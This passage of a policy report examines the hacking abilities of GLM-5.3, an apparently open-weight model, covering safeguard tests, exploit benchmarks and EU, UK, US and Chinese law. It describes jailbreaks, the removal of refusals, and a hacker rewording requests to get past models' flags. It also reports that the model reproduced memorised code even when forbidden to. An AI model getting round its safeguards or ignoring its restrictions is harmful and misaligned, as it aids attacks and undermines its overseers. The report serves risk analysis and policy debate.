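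Irregular's researchers also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had partly relied on code it reconstructed from memory. A model that has memorised the original program can compare it with the altered version, but it can't do this with a company's private software. Pogorelec reports that Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models. Tests on public code may therefore rank models fairly while overstating how well all of them would find flaws in unfamiliar code.

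### Why the safeguards did so little

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest a reason. That model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits but had no openly malicious framing, it never refused, even over as many as 300 turns.

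GLM-5.2's refusals thus depended mostly on how criminal a request sounded. This may partly be a compromise, because honest security researchers need exploits too. OpenAI can block nearly all such work for ordinary users of GPT-6 Astra because it gives vetted defenders a less restricted version. Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights, it could not give different people different versions, so refusing such work would have denied honest users this help and only slightly hindered criminals.

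The evidence for weak safeguards therefore comes from three organisations, although CAISI's detailed results concern the earlier model. Only Anthropic, which knows its own defences and chose the attacks, reports that Claude resisted the same attacks. FAR.AI's July comparison of hosted models gives this claim some independent support, since Claude Fable 5 was one of the two that resisted jailbreaking.

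The range of 64% to 100% also understates how easily a determined person could misuse GLM-5.3, because it comes from attempts to get past the model's refusals, and anyone with a copy of the model can remove those refusals. CAISI calls its results a lower bound for this reason.

### What a 12% success rate means for an attacker

An attacker can keep trying with a model that fails seven times out of eight. If each attempt has a 12.2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the odds of the next, the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.878^10, or about 27%. The attacker therefore has about a 73% chance of at least one success. At Mythos Preview's rate of 13.7%, the chance of at least one success is about 77%.

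Real attempts are not independent, because every attempt uses the same model. If GLM-5.3 fails because it lacks the knowledge to exploit a particular flaw, later attempts will probably fail for the same reason.

ExploitBench contains 41 flaws, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Ten attempts at each would make 410, the number in Anthropic's test. In an extreme case, a model could exploit five of these flaws every time and the other 36 never. It would also succeed in 50 of 410 attempts, but ten attempts at a randomly chosen flaw would give it the same 12.2% chance of exploiting it as one attempt.

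GLM-5.3 is presumably somewhere between this case and full independence, so its chance of exploiting a given flaw in ten attempts would be between 12% and 73%. Even 12% would be little reassurance to defenders as a group, because an attacker who doesn't care which organisation to rob can look for victims with one of the five flaws. An attacker with a single target may be stuck.

In real attacks, failures can also crash the target's software, alert its staff or get the attacker's connection blocked, all of which make later attempts harder. But an attacker can learn from an error message and do better next time. Attackers who can get the software can also practise on their own copy, and if they use a downloaded model, nobody else sees the failures.

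According to CAISI, ExploitBench also gives the model both the vulnerable program and the patch that repairs it. This is more help than an attacker would have with unfamiliar software. A high score is therefore evidence that the model can exploit flaws that already have a fix, which mainly threatens people who haven't installed it. As models get better at this, organisations have less time to install updates safely.

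### How far open models trail hosted ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability between open and hosted models shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared. In a July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it estimated that leading open models performed like the best hosted models of four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

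AISI tested the models in two ways. First, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and breaking codes. The tasks ranged from ones for people with technical skills but little security knowledge to ones for experts with ten years' experience. Second, it had each model attack simulated networks. Each model made ten attempts at the main one, which required a sequence of 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

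The researchers then looked for the hosted model that had performed about as well and compared the release dates.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Match on short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Match on the main simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of one long network attack (about $85 with either Opus model) | $46 | $1.19 |
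| Cost per task that both it and its Opus match always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

The open models were much cheaper, which makes repeated attempts more practical. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2, each using as much computing as one of these long attacks, would cost about $460. But these are the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models elsewhere. A cheap attempt can also be poor value. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost almost nothing per run on the main network but got less far than an older hosted model that was not the strongest of its time.

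The network results are weaker evidence than the short-task results because AISI had fewer networks to test on. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the main attack and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and may have slightly underestimated them.

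CAISI used a statistical model that combined several benchmarks and also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. In general ability, CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so the gap was smaller in hacking than overall.

AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would soon repeat the large advances Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3's weights came out about five months after Mythos Preview, and the model could build exploits almost as well. The lag behind closed models seems longer for whole attacks. Irregular thought GLM-5.3's results followed a pattern it first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2, about eight months before Z.ai's announcement.

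When hosted models improve quickly, an open model five months behind can be much weaker than the best one, so the gap in ability can grow even if the gap in months stays the same. Attackers who need the strongest model still have a reason to jailbreak a hosted one, as the espionage group did with Claude in 2025, but those who need only the ability of last spring's best model can now download an open model instead.

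### Whether GLM-5.3 has done any harm

By early October, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, though its weights had been available for more than a month. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made this point on 6 October in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. Lambert thinks the lack of attacks weakens the case for banning open models.

The argument has some force. Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned about open models with strong hacking skills, and Brockman responded within three days of Z.ai's announcement. If GLM-5.3 had made devastating attacks easy for anyone who downloaded it, some sign of them should have appeared within a month.

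But a month is too short to rule out much else. Attackers need time to set up a large model and connect it to their tools, and victims may not notice a break-in for weeks. Even when they do, they can rarely tell which model the attackers used. So attackers could have used GLM-5.3 in several serious attacks without any public evidence of it.

On 24 November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise began around the time GLM-5.3's weights were released, which suggests the model may have contributed. But the NCSC also pointed to free attack software and illegally resold access to hosted models, and either could account for much of the increase.

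Lambert and the NCSC may both be right, because Lambert was looking for serious attacks linked to one model, while the NCSC described a larger number of attacks that mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. GLM-5.3's main advance is in building difficult exploits, which is of little use to a criminal who can get in through an old flaw that the victim never fixed. Such a criminal may care more about a low price. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were already worried in June that GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking abilities much cheaper and easier to get.

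The evidence so far shows that cheap AI has made ordinary attacks more common, and that open models have probably contributed. It does not yet show that GLM-5.3 has enabled attacks that criminals could not otherwise have carried out. That could change quickly, since the groups able to use its strongest abilities are also likely to be the best at hiding how they work.

### What defenders gain

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. Baptista and Chen report that it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have access to advanced security tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control them. This complaint is reasonable because much of the world's software depends on code that small groups maintain, and these groups may lack the money or connections to join a programme for selected partners.

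*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a cheaper way for companies to look for hidden flaws in their systems. Z.ai launched the model alongside OpenVuln, a service that uses it to scan collections of code.

Independent evidence of the benefit comes from a test of the previous model, GLM-5.2. The security company Semgrep tested how well AI systems found a common kind of flaw that lets one user of a website open another user's records. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports an F1 score of about 39% for GLM-5.2 and between 32% and 37% for Anthropic's Claude Code. F1 scores fall when a system misses real flaws or reports false ones. Neither system is reliable enough to replace a human reviewer, but a small team could afford to run the open model often.

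Defenders can also keep confidential data in-house by running the model themselves, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 after the attack on its systems in July. But defenders take a risk if they give GLM-5.3 access to important systems. In Irregular's tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, even when explicitly forbidden to. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably such a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom.

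It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. But defenders have their own source code and can start before the software is on sale. Repeated attempts help them as much as they help attackers, because a developer can run a model on a program ten times, see which exploits succeed and fix those flaws before release. Whoever acts first has the advantage, so attackers have it with older software that nobody maintains.

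### How long defenders have to prepare

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, was an attempt to give defenders a new ability before everyone else so that they could act first. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Those defenders had almost five months before the public could download a model with similar skill at building exploits, while Z.ai gave its partners two weeks.

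The two delays worked together to some extent. Once a Glasswing partner had found and fixed a flaw over the summer, GLM-5.3 could no longer exploit it on an updated system. Organisations outside the project benefited too, but only if they installed the updates. AISI therefore treats the gap between open and hosted models as time to prepare, and repeats the NCSC's advice to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI.

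The next period of preparation began in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months, one that matches its hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. The gap could widen if developers like Z.ai offer their strongest models only as hosted services, or narrow if they improve as fast as Z.ai did between June and August. A security team planning for January would have only a few weeks left.

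## How the law treats makers, modifiers and hosts

A Chinese company made GLM-5.3, hobbyists removed its refusals, and an American platform hosted some of the altered copies. EU law can require the company to reduce the risk of misuse. It imposes almost no duties on the hobbyists, and the platform has to act mainly when somebody reports illegal content.

The main EU law is the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

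### What the EU requires of makers

Under the Act, the provider of a model is whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, inform businesses that build on them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, but these duties do little to address misuse.

Article 55 requires more, but only of providers whose models have "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. Providers must test these models (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The risks include help with hacking and with chemical or biological weapons.

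Open-weight models get only a partial exemption under the AI Act, which mostly spares their developers paperwork. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) explains that a model can qualify if its licence lets people use, change and redistribute it freely, but not if it has systemic risk. A developer who charges for the model, even if only commercial users pay, also loses the exemption. The developer of an open model powerful enough to have systemic risk therefore has the same duties to reduce misuse as OpenAI has for its strongest hosted models.

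Those duties are harder to carry out once the weights are public. The Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. OpenAI could comply by switching off a closed model, but Z.ai could only delete its own page for GLM-5.3. The Act is therefore most useful for open models before they are released. A provider that took Article 55 seriously would test a version without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The Act's voluntary code of practice supports this reading, because it mentions fine-tuning attacks as well as jailbreaks in describing how robust safeguards should be. Meta, which makes the well-known open Llama models, refused to sign the code.

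### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act could treat a person who removes a model's refusals as the provider of a new model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this applies only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. The guidelines' rule of thumb is that the change is significant if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

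According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a modifier who passes that threshold must meet the Article 53 duties for the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the new one does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

Removing safeguards takes far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, the researchers used up to 305 million tokens trying to restore dangerous biology knowledge to models trained on 550 billion. For a model of a given size, computing is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so this was about 0.06% of the original amount, or one six-hundredth of the threshold. Removing refusals takes even less computing. The 2024 experiment did this to a large model for less than $200, which could have passed the threshold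 only if the whole model had cost less than $600 to train.

The threshold is only indicative, though. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission will judge significant changes case by case. Somebody could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model greatly changes its systemic risk, even if its capabilities stay the same. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. The FAQ is probably the better guide to what the AI Office will do, so in practice the guidelines don't cover modifiers who remove safeguards with little compute.

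The high threshold makes sense because most people who fine-tune a model are doing something harmless, such as adapting it to a company's documents, and few of them could afford to evaluate it for systemic risk. The amount of computing used is also easy to measure and roughly indicates how much new ability a modifier could have added, though it is a poor measure of how much protection they have removed.

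The Commission could add a separate rule for people who deliberately disable the safeguards of a model with systemic risk. Since a hobbyist could hardly meet the Article 55 duties, the rule would amount to a ban on publishing such versions in the EU. It would also be hard to enforce against the more than 1,000 producers that 10a Labs counted.

### Two laws about harmful tools

The EU and the UK have also passed laws against particular kinds of AI tool. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records that three new provisions in Article 5, the AI Act's list of banned practices, began to apply on 2 December 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the package containing them also delayed other duties under the Act by up to 16 months.

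The ban covers AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), nobody may put a system on the EU market for this purpose, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, but the rule on safety measures can also apply to a general image generator whose makers never meant it to produce such images.

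The ban also applies to organisations that use these systems to make the images. But the Act does not count private, non-professional users as "deployers", so countries have to deal with them through their own criminal law.

The UK offence is narrower but harsher. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also a crime. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, which is wide enough to cover both a file of model weights and a website. A person who did not know what the thing was, and had no reason to suspect, has a defence.

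The offence was still not in force on 25 August 2026, according to the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The government seems to have moved faster on related offences for tools that make fake intimate images of adults. In October the Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

| | EU ban | UK offence |
|---|---|---|
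| Images covered | Non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Child sexual abuse images |
| General tool with poor safeguards | Covered if reasonable safety measures are missing | Covered only if someone made or adapted it for these images |
| Private possession | Not covered | Covered |
| Maximum penalty | Fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Five years in prison |

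### Whether the approach could extend to text models

The UK offence works because abuse images are illegal in themselves. A model trained on them has almost no lawful use, so the law needs only a few exceptions, such as for police and intelligence agencies. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that ministers can also authorise organisations to hold these models for testing. It adds that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets people who optimise models for abuse.

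An uncensored text model is different because it has many lawful uses. Its maker has adapted it to answer anything, which is hard to describe as adapting it for crime. A ban on possession would also need exceptions for security researchers, novelists and many others, few of whom would have an official body to vouch for them.

A law based on intent is more practical, and the UK already has two such laws. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program intending it to be used for hacking, or believing that it is likely to be. The Fraud Act 2006 covers making or supplying programs for use in fraud. When a seller advertises a chatbot for phishing, as FraudGPT's seller did, the advertisement provides much of the evidence for a prosecution. A new offence would not make it easier for the police to find the seller.

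In March 2026 Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, proposed much broader offences. One of her amendments, printed in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made it a crime to supply a chatbot that produces tactics or target selection for terrorism or violence, to supply one without assessing that risk, or to identify the risk and release the chatbot without trying to reduce it. Kidron cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight of ten chatbots would help plan a shooting.

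The House of Lords approved a set of chatbot offences on 18 March (RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, 2026), but the House of Commons rejected them in April (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026). Sarah Jones, the minister responsible, told MPs that regulation was "a more effective and proportionate tool than the criminal law" and would also reach foreign companies (Hansard). The Conservative MP Caroline Dinenage objected that nobody waits for an aircraft to crash before thinking about its safety features.

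Both had a point. The amendment's literal wording would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that *produces* forbidden text, so a provider would have committed it whenever someone tricked its model into doing so. That would be unworkable, because the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025. The proposed duties to assess and reduce risks avoid this problem and resemble the EU's requirement for reasonable safety measures.

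If legislators applied such a duty to open-weight text models, they would have to decide whether a reasonable safeguard must survive deliberate removal. Judging by the University of Waterloo's tests, no leading open model would currently meet that standard. Without it, a developer could comply by making a model refuse harmful requests, even if a hobbyist then removed those refusals for everyone.

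### Platforms and chatbot services

A host's liability depends mostly on what it knows. Under the UK offence, a platform is not liable for storing an abuse-image generator uploaded by a user if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule for illegal content in general. It also requires hosts to give people a way to report such content, but does not require them to monitor everything users upload. These rules give platforms little reason to search for illegal uploads, which fits Hugging Face's practice of relying largely on complaints.

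People who run a platform to help offenders get no such protection. Section 77 of the Crime and Policing Act sets a maximum sentence of ten years for running an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, though that section was not in force in August either.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to do more than respond to complaints. They must have systems that protect users from illegal content, according to Woodhouse (2026) in *The Online Safety Act*. The Act covers services with links to the UK where users share their own content, which seems to include model-sharing sites. But an ordinary uncensored text model is not illegal content, so none of these laws requires Hugging Face to remove most of the roughly 12,000 that researchers have counted.

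The Online Safety Act also leaves out some chatbots. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains that it does not cover a chatbot that talks to each user separately, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers and does not generate pornography. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers close this gap by extending the rules to illegal AI-generated content and to the use of AI services for "priority offences", a list of serious crimes that includes fraud and terrorism. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the Online Safety Act at 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

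Ministers have begun to use this power. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a seven-week consultation on 8 December. New rules could affect companies that openly sell access to uncensored models, because those companies have a business to lose, but an anonymous seller on a crime forum would probably ignore the rules. The rules would not apply to a model on someone's own computer, because that isn't an internet service.

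### Whether jailbreaking is a crime

Jailbreaking a hosted model usually breaks the provider's terms, so the provider can close the account. It is less clear whether jailbreaking is also a crime, because legislators wrote hacking laws for people who get into computers without permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse access they already have. A customer who tricks a chatbot through an ordinary account seems closer to misusing existing access. A prosecutor could still argue that the safeguards put some of the model's answers off limits.

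The law is clearer about people who use somebody else's account. Microsoft sued members of a group for computer fraud, among other claims. The group had used stolen API keys to reach Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models, bypassed the safeguards and resold the access. The same reasoning would apply to the attackers Anthropic found using stolen keys, whether or not they jailbroke a model.

Users can also commit crimes with a model's answers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes the hacker who attacked at least 14 companies with Claude and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Claude flagged nine, and he got past those flags by rewording his requests. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from legitimate testing without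 knowing the user's intent. A court can examine intent using evidence the model never had, but only after the attack has harmed the victims.

### The American argument and China's draft controls

The US argument over open-weight models in 2026 has been at least as much about competition as about misuse. In July, officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies generally need a licence to supply. Even Dean Ball, a senior figure at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain how good Moonshot's new model was.

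The Entity List is a weak tool against models that are free to download. It can make American chips harder for a company to buy, but it does not stop anyone from using weights the company has published. The US put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the list in January 2025, and the company later released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Uren opposes an outright ban on foreign open models because they are cheap and useful to defenders such as Hugging Face. He also expected China to become uneasy about its companies publishing powerful models with safeguards that anyone can remove.

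On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

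The exemption reflects the fact that nobody can recall GLM-5.3. The licensing could matter more, because it might let the ministry review a powerful new model before its developer publishes the weights. The draft also lets foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which could encourage developers to host their strongest models rather than publish the weights.

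### Whether restriction can work once copies exist

In June, Uren called keeping dangerous models from malicious people "an unwinnable battle". He thinks the hacker with 14 victims could have automated his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model he could have run himself. On this view, governments should focus on securing their own systems and those of companies. A national ban would also mainly affect people who obey it. If the US banned Chinese open models, American defenders would lose access to them, while criminals abroad would keep their copies.

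The case for restriction is that a downloaded model does not improve much by itself. As defenders fix the flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit, it will become less useful to attackers, who will want its successors. Few companies can build those successors, so regulating the companies is much easier than regulating the people who download the models. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so governments could impose legal duties on the companies that rent it out. Delaying attackers' access to new models by even a few months would give defenders more time to prepare.

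Restricting the release of open models is probably too late to prevent their use in ordinary hacking, because the models already released are good enough for it. Restrictions could still delay the release of open models with new abilities, such as running a difficult attack from start to finish without help. But the US, China and any other country whose companies catch up would all have to maintain the restrictions, because a single release would make the ability permanently available.
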